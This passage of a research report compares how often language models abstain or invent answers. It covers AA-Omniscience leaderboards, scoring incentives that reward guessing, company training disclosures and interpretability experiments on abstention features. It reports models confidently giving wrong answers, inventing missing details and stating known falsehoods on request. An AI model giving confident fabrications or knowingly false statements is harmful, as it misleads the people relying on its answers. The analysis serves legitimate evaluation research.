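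Some interfaces also prevent users from setting the temperature, as Villani and colleagues report for GPT-5.4, which they used as a judge. Users then can't follow the standard recipe for semantic entropy, which needs two different temperatures. They could still sample at the company's setting and choose a threshold for those scores. That threshold would work as long as the setting stayed the same, but it would not be comparable with one from a model sampled at temperature 1. The paper also describes GPT-5.4 as a routing model. If such a system sends different questions to different underlying models, a single threshold covers a mixture of score distributions, and its false-alarm rate could change whenever the routing does.

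### Where separate thresholds are practical

Separate thresholds are most practical for short factual questions put to a model whose version doesn't change. A company can write a few hundred questions with known answers and reuse them for every new model, with a language model grading each model's answers. Switching from Llama to Claude would then require generating a few thousand answers, grading them automatically, and having a person check some of the grades. A shared threshold would save little work, so there is little reason to rely on one.

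Separate thresholds are much less attractive for long or open-ended answers, where someone has to grade each new model's output by hand, and for services that change models often or without notice. They are also less useful for highly accurate models. If a model errs 5% of the time, controlling the false-alarm rate takes only about 210 graded answers, but confirming that the detector catches a useful share of errors takes around 2,000. Even then, most of its warnings may be false, and if the remaining errors are mostly wrong answers that the model gives consistently, no threshold on semantic entropy will catch them.

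## How often each company's models abstain on public benchmarks

The AA-Omniscience benchmark is the fullest public record of how often different models decline to answer. It comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models. Its leaderboards show large gaps between companies, but the company with the lowest score for invented answers has changed several times within a year.

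### How AA-Omniscience scores a reply

The original benchmark has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, the sciences and the humanities. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to write the questions from authoritative sources, discard ambiguous ones and keep those that only an expert should be able to answer. Each question has one short answer, such as a name, date or number. The models answer without search or other tools.

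The instruction is to give only the answer, with no explanation, and to say so if the model doesn't know or needs more context, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". It doesn't include the number of points deducted for a wrong answer.

A second language model sorts the replies into four classes. For a question about the energy content of coal coke, 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct, 28.0 is incorrect, and a reply saying the model isn't certain of the value counts as not attempted. A reply that disclaims knowledge and then names two candidates also counts as not attempted, even if one of them is right. Blank replies and refusals of any kind are put in the same class, so it can include safety refusals as well as abstentions.

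From the numbers of correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) and not attempted (a) replies, Jackson and colleagues compute two scores:

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the replies that were not fully correct. Because the rate leaves out correct answers, a model that answers most questions correctly can have a high rate and still be wrong on a modest share of all questions.

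On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version current in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 at its maximum effort setting is right on 68% of questions and has a net score of 46, so it must be wrong on 22%. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it doesn't get right, is therefore 22/32, or about 69%. For Gemini 4 Carbon at its high setting, the leaderboard highlights a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. The share it gets right, R, follows from 0.54 = R − 0.11 × (1 − R), so R = 0.65/1.11, or 59%.

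| | Net score | Hallucination rate | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 54 | 11% | 59% | 5% | 37% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 46 | 69% | 68% | 22% | 10% |

(The first row adds to 101 because of rounding.) Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, but it is wrong almost five times as often.

Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on this leaderboard, at 4%. Its net score is outside the top three, so it can't be above 46, and the same calculation puts its accuracy at no more than about 48%. Argon therefore declines or only partly answers at least about half of the questions. The leaderboard doesn't yet include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2.

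Subtracting a model's hallucination rate from 100% also doesn't give its abstention rate. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the original questions, was right on 67.2% and had a hallucination rate of 72.6%. It was therefore wrong on 23.8%, partly right on 2.4% and declined only 6.6%. Claude Opus 5 declined 12.2%. In Jackson and colleagues' tests, Claude 4.5 Haiku was right on 16% of questions and wrong on about 22%. It is almost certainly the model they report as attempting only 42%, the lowest share of the 36 models tested. The next lowest was 65%.

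A model that declined every question would have a net score of 0. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that such a model would have ranked fourth at launch, because only three models scored above zero. They suggest that a future version could subtract half a point for a wrong answer instead of a whole one. A model that answered everything with 50% accuracy would then score 25, compared with 0 for one that declined everything.

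### A year of changing leaders

| Date | Lowest hallucination rate | Highest net score |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 (launch) | Claude 4.5 Haiku, 26% | Claude 4.1 Opus, 5 |
| March 2026 | Claude 4.5 Haiku, 25% | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 33 |
| April 2026 | Grok 4.20, 17% | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 33 |
| August 2026 | MiniCPM5-1B, 1% | Claude Fable 5, 43 |
| September 2026 | MiniCPM5-1B, 1% | GPT-6 Astra, 44 |
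| November 2026 (version 1.1) | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 |

At launch, three Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), with Haiku at 26% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.1 Opus both at 48%. (Artificial Analysis reports 28% for Haiku elsewhere.) Grok 4 had a rate of 64%, and GPT-5 at high effort had 81%. GPT-5 answered slightly more questions correctly than Claude 4.1 Opus, 39% against 36%, but it answered about 49% of all questions incorrectly, compared with 31% for Claude.

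The lead in net score didn't last. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* soon reported that Google's new model scored 13, mainly because it was 14 points more accurate than the previous best. By Artificial Analysis' April 2026 *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, the lead in hallucination rate was gone too. Two versions of xAI's Grok 4.20 had rates of 17% and 22%, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro had a rate of 25%.

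MiniCPM5-1B, first on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboards for August and September, has only about a billion parameters. Models of that size answered about 4% to 7% of these questions correctly in March. If MiniCPM5-1B is similar, it got its 1% by declining to answer almost every question. The large models leading on net score at that time did so by answering more questions correctly. When Fable 5 took first place in June, Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed this to accuracy, not a low hallucination rate (an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 9% of the questions in its place).

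Anthropic's newer models also abstain less often. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that the hallucination rate rose by 14 points between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, to 50%, although the net score improved by 7. Fable 5.1 also abstained less than Fable 5, answering 1.8% more of the questions correctly and 1.8% more incorrectly, so the two had the same net score.

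### Claude 4.1 Opus at 48% and at 0%

In March 2026, the summary at the top of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard listed a hallucination rate of 0% for both Claude 4.1 Opus and the older Claude 4 Opus. At the benchmark's launch four months earlier, the rate for Claude 4.1 Opus was 48%. That figure is consistent with the model's other launch results, in which wrong answers were 31% of all responses, or about 48% of the 64% that were not correct.

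The 0% figure can't be right. A model with no wrong answers has a net score equal to its accuracy. With its launch accuracy of 36%, Claude 4.1 Opus would have scored 36 and led the table, but the same summary lists Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 33 and Claude Opus 4.6 third with 14. The detailed data below the summary list accuracy and hallucination rates for more than 200 models and settings, but include neither of the two Opus models. Most likely, the website displayed a missing value as zero and then sorted it as the lowest rate. The lowest rate supported by data in March was 25%, for Claude 4.5 Haiku without reasoning, and the rate for xAI's Grok 3 mini was slightly higher.

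### Differences within one company

The March data are detailed enough to show whether low rates hold across all of a company's models. The table groups the entries by model family and treats each reasoning setting as a separate entry, as the leaderboard does. The GPT row includes OpenAI's o-series and gpt-oss models.

| Family | Entries | Lowest rate | Median rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
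| Claude | 17 | 25% | 51% | 78% |
| Grok | 8 | 25% | 75% | 85% |
| GPT | 31 | 38% | 78% | 94% |
| Llama | 7 | 42% | 78% | 87% |
| Gemini | 15 | 50% | 87% | 93% |
| Qwen | 47 | 37% | 87% | 96% |

Claude models had a lower median than any other family, by at least 24 points, so Anthropic's reputation for cautious models had some basis at that time. But every family spans more than 40 points, and the ranges overlap almost completely. Knowing only that a model came from OpenAI, for example, was not enough to tell whether its rate was closer to 40% or 90%. The medians are also a rough guide because they mix old and new models of very different sizes.

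Successive versions of a model can differ as much as model families do. Gemini 3 Pro at its high setting and Gemini 3.1 Pro had nearly the same accuracy, 56% and 55%, but hallucination rates of 91% and 50%. The share of all questions answered wrongly fell from 40% to 22%. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports a smaller drop in the hallucination rate, 38 points, which is still larger than the difference between the Claude and GPT medians. The August and November 2024 versions of GPT-4o had hallucination rates of 59% and 38%.

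The setting matters too, since users can often choose how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Rate with reasoning off or minimal | Rate with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 25% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66% | 46% (max) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 61% (max) |
| GPT-5.1 | 90% | 51% (high) |
| GPT-5 mini | 88% | 42% (medium), 54% (high) |
| GPT-5.2 | 61% | 61% (medium), 80% (xhigh) |
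| Kimi K2.5 | 48% | 65% |
| GLM-4.6 | 66% | 95% |

Reasoning lowered the rate for most of the Claude models and for GPT-5.1, but raised it for two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.6. For GPT-5 mini, moving from minimal to medium effort cut wrong answers from 72% of all questions to 33%, while accuracy rose only from 18% to 22%. At high effort, wrong answers rose again to 41%. More reasoning does not consistently make models more or less likely to abstain.

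Temperature could explain a small part of these differences. Artificial Analysis samples at temperature 0 without reasoning and 0.6 with it, unless the developer recommends another value, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. This seems unlikely to explain gaps of 20 points or more in both directions.

### Changes to the questions and the grader

The last row of the leaders table uses version 1.1 of the benchmark, released in October 2026, and Artificial Analysis warns that its scores are not directly comparable with those from the original version. The company cut the benchmark to 3,000 questions, removing those that had become too easy and the 600 it had published. It also corrected faulty questions and added new ones. Most models scored lower on the new questions, so comparing Argon's 4% with Grok 4.20's 17% doesn't measure progress. Argon's score can be compared with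 Fable 5.1's 69%, because both models answered the new questions.

There is little sign that developers train on the public questions in version 1.1. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of 0.2 points.

Rates also changed within the original version. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that GPT-5.6 Luna replaced Gemini 3 Flash Preview as the grader for AA-Omniscience on 6 August 2026. Claude Fable 5 was on the leaderboard before and after this change. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* gives the model a net score of 40 and a hallucination rate of 55% at launch in June. Artificial Analysis reported the September figures.

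| Claude Fable 5 | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 61% | 21% | 17% | 55% |
| September 2026 | 65% | 22% | 13% | 64% |

The rate rose by 9 points mostly because its denominator, the number of replies not graded correct, shrank. The share of questions answered wrongly rose by only about 1 point. The new grader may have marked as correct some answers that the old one marked as partly correct. Opus 5's rate rose similarly. The Decoder reported it as 50% at launch, and the model's accuracy of 61% and net score of 37 on the August leaderboard imply about 62%.

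The company says the new grader changed most models' scores on its overall intelligence index by less than a point. The hallucination rate is more sensitive, especially for accurate models, because it is the share of wrong answers among only those replies that aren't fully right. If a model is right on 90% of questions, moving one percentage point of all replies from "partly right" to "wrong" raises its rate by 10 points. The share of all questions answered wrongly is a steadier measure for comparing models over time.

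### Willingness to answer, or knowledge of one's limits

Critics could object that such a benchmark measures how willing a model is to answer under one particular instruction, not how well it recognises what it doesn't know. There is good evidence that willingness depends on the instruction, since Llama and Gemma expressed uncertainty far more often when Kim and colleagues added a sentence inviting them to say "I don't know". AA-Omniscience's instruction includes such a sentence, so its results may be a poor guide to ordinary conversations, where users rarely include one.

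A model's abstention rate can also differ greatly between benchmarks. *KGHaluBench*, which draws its questions from a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts), reports rates of 56% for GPT-oss-20B, 50% for GPT-5 mini and 49% for Claude Sonnet 4. The last two had similar rates in the March AA-Omniscience data, where GPT-5 mini declined or partly answered 45% of questions at medium effort, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so on 46% without reasoning and 56% with it. But GPT-oss-20B, which had the highest rate of the three on *KGHaluBench*, had one of the lowest on AA-Omniscience, where it declined or partly answered only 5% of questions at high effort and 11% at low effort. The benchmarks differ in their questions and set-up, and either could explain the gap.

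Every model on AA-Omniscience receives the same instruction, so the differences between them apply to anyone who uses a similar one. The scores can also help separate a model's willingness to abstain from its ability to tell which of its answers are doubtful. A model that became more reluctant to answer without that ability would lose right and wrong answers in equal proportion.

Gemini 3 Pro gave a right or wrong answer to 96% of questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so for 78%. If the newer model had chosen its extra abstentions at random, accuracy would have fallen from 56% to about 45%. It fell only to 55%, so nearly all of the extra abstentions seem to have replaced wrong answers. GPT-4o was only somewhat better than random at choosing what to decline. Between August and November, the share of questions to which it gave a right or wrong answer fell from 69% to 50%. Its accuracy fell from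 24% to 20%, and random abstention would have lowered it to 17%.

This comparison is valid only if the two versions learned the same facts, which may not be true. Gemini 3.1 Pro could have learned more and also begun to abstain more often at random, and the result would look the same. A cleaner test would give one model several instructions, from "always answer" to "answer only if certain", and measure its accuracy at each level of coverage. A leaderboard that uses one instruction measures accuracy at only one level.

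Even so, the results are clear enough to say that abstention depends mainly on the model version and its reasoning setting. The instruction also matters, though AA-Omniscience holds it fixed. The company that made a model is a weak predictor of how often it abstains. In March 2026 knowing that a model came from Anthropic was of some help, but by November Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was giving wrong answers on about 69% of the questions it didn't get right, while two Google models had rates of 4% and 11%. Anthropic's models also differed widely from each other by then. Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort had a higher net score than Fable 5.1 with lower accuracy, and its rate can't have been much above 53%. A study that compares detectors on "Claude" and "Gemini" should therefore name the exact versions, reasoning settings and instruction, because changing any of these could reverse which family abstains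 more.

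## Scoring incentives and what companies say about training

In November 2025, ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek were each asked "What does PGGB stand for?" Each invented a different expansion, and none gave the Production Guild of Great Britain or abstained. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue that models guess because developers score them in ways that reward guessing. Three of the paper's four authors are current or former OpenAI employees.

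### When guessing pays

Suppose that a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer costs c and an abstention scores 0. A model with probability p of being right can expect to score p − (1 − p)c if it answers. This is better than abstaining only when

p > c / (1 + c).

| Penalty for a wrong answer (c) | Answer only if confidence exceeds | Expected score of an answer held with 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
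| 0 | 0% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 |

With no penalty, a wrong answer scores the same as an abstention, so even a wild guess raises the expected score. A random guess at a stranger's birthday is right about one time in 365, while "I don't know" always scores zero. Partial credit for abstaining can create the same incentives as a penalty for wrong answers. Credit of 0.75 is equivalent to a penalty of 3, because in both cases guessing raises the expected score only when confidence is above 75%.

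Most popular tests don't penalise wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from influential leaderboards and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even WildBench may favour bluffing, because its grading instructions suggest 3 or 4 points out of 10 for a reply that doesn't help the user, but 5 or 6 for a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

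The tendency to invent answers begins earlier, when the base model learns to predict text. Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. In a simplified model of training, Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-calibrated base model's hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of such facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It should rarely get national capitals wrong, because they appear many times. Post-training could replace the invented birthdays with abstentions, but most benchmarks give no points for abstaining, so the model would only lose the points it gets from occasional lucky guesses.

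The arithmetic shows how a model should behave to get a high score, but it doesn't show how any company trains its models. Kalai and colleagues plausibly argue that developers choose data, methods and finished models based on benchmark scores, but they did not train models under different scoring rules to test the effect. The argument alone also can't explain why model families differ, since every company competes on much the same leaderboards.

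### Similar knowledge, different policies

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares GPT-5-thinking-mini with the older o4-mini on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues later repeated the comparison, calling the newer model GPT-5-mini. They asked the questions first alone, then with a statement that only correct answers would earn credit, so the model should make its best guess. They call a question that states its scoring rule an "open rubric" question.

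| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| 2026, no rule stated | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| 2026, no rule stated | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| 2026, told to guess | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| 2026, told to guess | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

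In the 2025 figures, o4-mini's accuracy is 2 percentage points higher than GPT-5-thinking-mini's, but it makes almost three times as many errors. A leaderboard that deducted even a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer would rank GPT-5-thinking-mini higher.

When the rule is stated, GPT-5-mini, which usually abstains, becomes the more accurate model. The instruction can't have taught it new facts, so it must have been abstaining on some questions it could answer correctly. Its low default accuracy therefore reflects both gaps in its knowledge and a higher default confidence threshold for answering than the other model's. The two models can correctly answer about the same number of SimpleQA questions.

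GPT-5-mini also tended to abstain on questions it would have answered wrongly. The instruction made it answer a further 61.7% of the questions but raised its accuracy by only 5.8 points. If its other answers stayed about the same, only about 9% of the extra answers were right, compared with 43% of those it gave by default.

Even so, GPT-5-mini would by default answer too often on a test that deducts one point for each wrong answer. Per hundred questions, it would gain 16.0 points and lose 20.8, for a score of −4.8, while a model that never answered would score 0.

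### One detector on four companies' models

Kalai and colleagues also ran SimpleQA on larger models from four companies, using default settings. For each model, they published the accuracy and a score that subtracts a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. The accuracy minus this score is the share of wrong answers, and the questions answered neither correctly nor wrongly are abstentions.

They then added a simple sampling-based detector. The model answers twice, then judges whether its two answers are consistent. If they are, the system gives the first answer, and otherwise it replies "I don't know". This resembles semantic entropy with two samples and a fixed threshold. The last two columns give the detector's detection and false-alarm rates, counting withheld answers as flagged.

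| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right when told to guess | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 71% | 68% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 50% | 68% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 49% | 68% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 46% | 33% | 8% |

(The published scores have two decimal places, so the detection rates could be off by up to about six points.)

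Claude Opus 4.5 was the only one of the four models that abstained often. Telling it to guess raised its accuracy by 9 points, while the other models gained at most 1. It had trailed GPT-5 by 12 points and now trailed by 4, so most of the apparent knowledge gap between the two came from how willing each was to guess.

The detector results are unusual evidence on threshold transfer because they come from applying the same rule to four commercial families. The rule worked about equally well on Gemini and GPT-5. On Grok 4 it caught the same share of errors but withheld about twice the share of right answers. On Claude it caught only half as large a share of errors. One possible reason is that Claude had already abstained on many questions where its answers would have varied, so a larger proportion of its remaining errors would be repeated ones. But each model judged the consistency of its own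 answers, so Claude may instead have been a more lenient judge.

Stating a penalty of 1 in the prompt improved every model's score under that penalty. Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22 and Claude's from 0.07 to 0.14. The models generally abstained more as the stated confidence requirement rose, but not nearly enough to follow the answering rule reliably. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the detector, so they would have done better by never answering.

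Kalai and colleagues conclude that ordinary benchmarks should state their scoring rules. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, adding the detector lowered all four models' scores by 3 to 13 points, which gives developers a reason not to use it. When the rule was stated, the detector raised the score at every penalty, including 0, where it chose the better of the two answers instead of abstaining. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that tests without a stated rule are closer to real use, since people rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be. A model could learn to follow stated penalties perfectly and still guess too often in ordinary conversation.

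### Reasoning training and unanswerable questions

Reasoning models often learn from problems with checkable answers, and rewarding only right answers has the same flaw as a benchmark that doesn't penalize wrong ones. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that this kind of training makes models abstain less. It tests 20 models on 20 datasets that include more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg/kg, without giving the dog's weight. Others rest on false premises or have no known answer. The benchmark defines abstention more broadly than this report does, counting requests for clarification and answers with caveats.

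To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary assistants they were built from, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average when they should have abstained. They did worse even on mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training usually targets. Kirichenko and colleagues found that, in the examples they examined, the models often invented information missing from the problem and then solved the completed version.

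The published stages of Tülu 3 allow a more direct test of reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on examples and then on preferences improved abstention for most kinds of question, but the last stage, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, reduced it. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the clear-cut reward for correct answers caused this drop, though they did not test a reward that credits abstaining.

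In the two open models, raising the reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens generally improved accuracy, but abstention stayed level or fell. The models often expressed uncertainty while reasoning and then gave a definite final answer, which again suggests a policy of answering anyway, not just a failure to notice when they should abstain. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped both reasoning and ordinary models do so.

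These results don't show that reasoning models must abstain less. GPT-5-thinking-mini, a reasoning model, abstained on more than half of SimpleQA. Kirichenko and colleagues found mixed results across effort settings for OpenAI's o1, and on AA-Omniscience, turning reasoning on lowered the hallucination rates of several Claude models. The 24% figure comes from only two pairs of open-weight models, and noticing a missing detail in a question is a different task from recognising a failure to recall a date. The effect probably depends on what the training rewards, and companies seldom publish that.

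### What companies say they train for

OpenAI has published the clearest preference for abstaining over answering wrongly. Its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. OpenAI says in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that it taught Astra to understand the Model Spec by having it work through many varied examples. The two documents indicate that OpenAI intends its models to abstain rather than give wrong answers.

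However, ranking abstentions above errors does not determine how confident a model should be before it answers. Error penalties of 0.01 and 9 both produce that ranking, but the confidence needed to justify answering is about 1% with the first and 90% with the second. OpenAI also says that it trains its reasoning models through reinforcement learning, but its summary of that training does not give the reward for an abstention. An outsider therefore can't work out from these statements how often Astra should abstain.

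Anthropic says less about abstention when it describes training. Its *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. In the training section, Anthropic says that post-training aimed to align the model's behaviour with the values in Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, but does not describe how training scores right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. DeepLearning.AI's article *Behold Mythos!* lists the training data and methods of the previous generation, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as undisclosed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful change in the training summary for the next version.

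Kalai and colleagues cite Google's Gemini 3 launch announcement as an example of a company using SimpleQA accuracy as a headline figure, which the benchmark's creators did not intend. The announcement is evidence of what Google chose to advertise, but not of what it rewarded in training. For xAI, their paper provides only Grok 4's test results, which also don't show how the company treats abstention in training. Either company may have disclosed this elsewhere.

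### What companies measure

Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on the public part of AA-Omniscience, whose net score penalises errors according to the c = 1 rule. The model scored 0.57, slightly below Mythos 5 but within the margin of error. Anthropic says that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

Artificial Analysis measured a rise of 1.8 points in both right and wrong answers from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. Whether that is a step backwards depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. The two rises cancel out if the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, but they lower the score by 3.6 points per hundred questions if the penalty is 3. The two versions therefore look equally good on Anthropic's chosen metric, but someone using the model for medical questions might prefer the older one.

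The company had used similar scoring before. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model correctly answered 60.1% of the questions in an internal set called 100Q-Hard and was unsure on 12.9%. It was therefore wrong on 27.0%, for a net score of 33.1 points. This shows that Anthropic monitors the tradeoff between answering and abstaining, but not that it uses the net score as a training reward.

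A model can also improve on one measure of hallucination and worsen on another. In about 4,100 automated test scenarios, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 invented the contents of files and user requests less often than earlier models. It also made fewer false claims to have finished a task. But it gave more wrong answers to factual questions than Mythos 5, and it was more willing than recent Claude models, when a system prompt asked it to, to state something it had recognised as false. Stating a known falsehood differs from confabulation because the model isn't filling a gap in its knowledge.

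OpenAI's main hallucination test for GPT-6 Astra uses ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. OpenAI reports whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the flagged one. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures, especially at low reasoning settings. But a model can avoid errors either by knowing more or by declining to answer more often, and the section on hallucinations gives no abstention rate, so readers can't tell how much each contributed. The SimpleQA table that OpenAI published in 2025 did list right answers, errors and abstentions separately.

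In another test, which is closer to measuring abstention, OpenAI gives the model a task that would normally require web search, disables the search tool, and checks whether the model admits this in its final reply. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol left this out ten times as often as Astra. This is good evidence that Astra is more honest about a missing tool, but recognising missing knowledge is harder, because the model gets no error message when it has forgotten something.

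The effort setting also makes OpenAI's published scores harder to interpret. Fortune (2026) noted a disclaimer in the company's announcement of Astra that scores are "the maximum at any effort". Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told the magazine that the system card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations. Abstention rates can change greatly with effort, so the best score across all settings is a poor guide to how a model behaves at any one setting.

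### An objection from OpenAI

In an online discussion of GPT-5.5's results on a test without web search, an OpenAI employee objected that the company trains its models to search. The employee also pointed out that the test records only whether a model attempts an answer, so it gives no credit for a hedge such as "I think it's X, but I'm not sure". A model that asks more clarifying questions looks better on the test, even if it would hallucinate just as often after the user replied. The employee added that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy and that recent GPT models had improved on OpenAI's internal test, but conceded that Anthropic had done better on this one.

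Search matters to anyone choosing a chatbot, since a model that can look up a fact doesn't need to remember it. It matters less for explaining why families differ, because no model can search during these tests. OpenAI may have relied on search to reduce errors and put less effort into getting models to abstain when they can't search, but the employee did not say so.

A reader can treat "probably 1987, but check" differently from "1987", but a grader that allows only right, wrong or abstained usually can't, which is a real limitation. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the same simplification in their own scoring. But hedging is unlikely to explain most of the gap on AA-Omniscience, because models are instructed to give a bare answer or abstain.

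### What outsiders can infer about training

Claude Opus 4.5 abstains often on SimpleQA, which could be because Anthropic penalised wrong answers during training, because it fine-tuned the model on examples of abstention, or because the people or models rating its answers preferred cautious ones. These methods could produce the same abstention rate on one benchmark and quite different behaviour elsewhere. For instance, a model that had mostly imitated examples might abstain on questions that resemble them and guess on others.

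Changing a model's instructions, as Kalai and colleagues did, can show that it has answers it withholds by default, but not how it acquired that default. Anthropic's published training summary is too general to explain why Claude Opus 4.5 abstained so much more than its competitors. The company reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less than Mythos 5 but does not say whether it intended the change. OpenAI states its goal more clearly, but without knowing the reward for abstaining or Astra's abstention rate, outsiders can't tell how far training achieved it.

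## Experiments on what happens inside a model when it abstains

To investigate why a model abstains, which company documents don't reveal, researchers can change its internal activity as it runs and see whether it then answers or abstains. Many of these experiments use features, patterns of internal activity that track a recognisable concept, such as an unfamiliar name. Researchers raise or lower a feature's activity, or switch off part of the network, while keeping the prompt the same. If the model switches between answering and abstaining, that feature or part can influence abstention, although the model may not normally rely on it.

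### Familiar names in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied what determines whether Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question. They built a substitute network that approximates Haiku's computation with 30 million features, used it to form hypotheses, and tested them by intervening in Haiku itself.

One test used an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin. When Haiku continued the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it produced the made-up answer "Pickleball". When a user asked the same thing in a chat, Haiku apologised and replied that it could find no record of such a person. The researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that appear to be active by default in any chat. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group further. A question about Michael Jordan activates "known answer" features, which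 suppress the "can't answer" group, and Haiku replies "Basketball".

| Question | Normal reply | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Abstains | Raise "known answer" features | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Lower "known answer" features | Sometimes gives words such as "Hypothetical" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Raise "unknown name" features | Does not abstain |
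| A paper by Josh Batson | Abstains | Raise "known answer" features | Invents an answer |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Names a paper by other people | Lower "known answer" features | Abstains if the change is large enough |

The Karpathy case shows how a familiar name can lead to an invented answer. The name of this well-known deep learning researcher weakly activated Haiku's "known answer" features, and Haiku then named a famous deep learning paper that he did not write. The features seem to respond to whether the name is familiar, which is only a rough guide to whether Haiku has learned the particular fact. Haiku could also give the same plausible guess in every sample, and semantic entropy would then miss the error.

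The third row of the table did not fit the hypothesis. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, so Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. They chose these prompts because their method worked on them, and they estimate that it gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try.

### Entity recognition in open models

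The Haiku study built on earlier work with open models. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. They then found features that were active almost only on known entities or almost only on unknown ones, with the same pattern in all four types.

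In the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, raising the unknown-entity feature made the model abstain on almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Raising the known-entity feature reduced abstention slightly, and changing the weights so the model could no longer produce the unknown-entity signal reduced it greatly. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

Raising the unknown-entity feature also made later parts of the network, including those that retrieve facts about the entity, attend less to the entity's name. Some of the extra abstentions could therefore occur because the model was blocked from recalling those facts.

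*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) repeated the unknown-entity intervention and found that abstentions rose from 132 to 316 out of 400. The original scoring rule, which searches for set phrases, would have counted 369, making the effect look larger than it was.

A model can carry a clear internal signal that an entity is made up and still answer questions about it. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) tested four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. One direction in their hidden states separated fake entities from real ones perfectly, but pushing the hidden states along it barely changed how often the models refused, and made fabrication worse. A different direction controlled refusal but detected fake entities poorly.

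### The commit-abstain circuit

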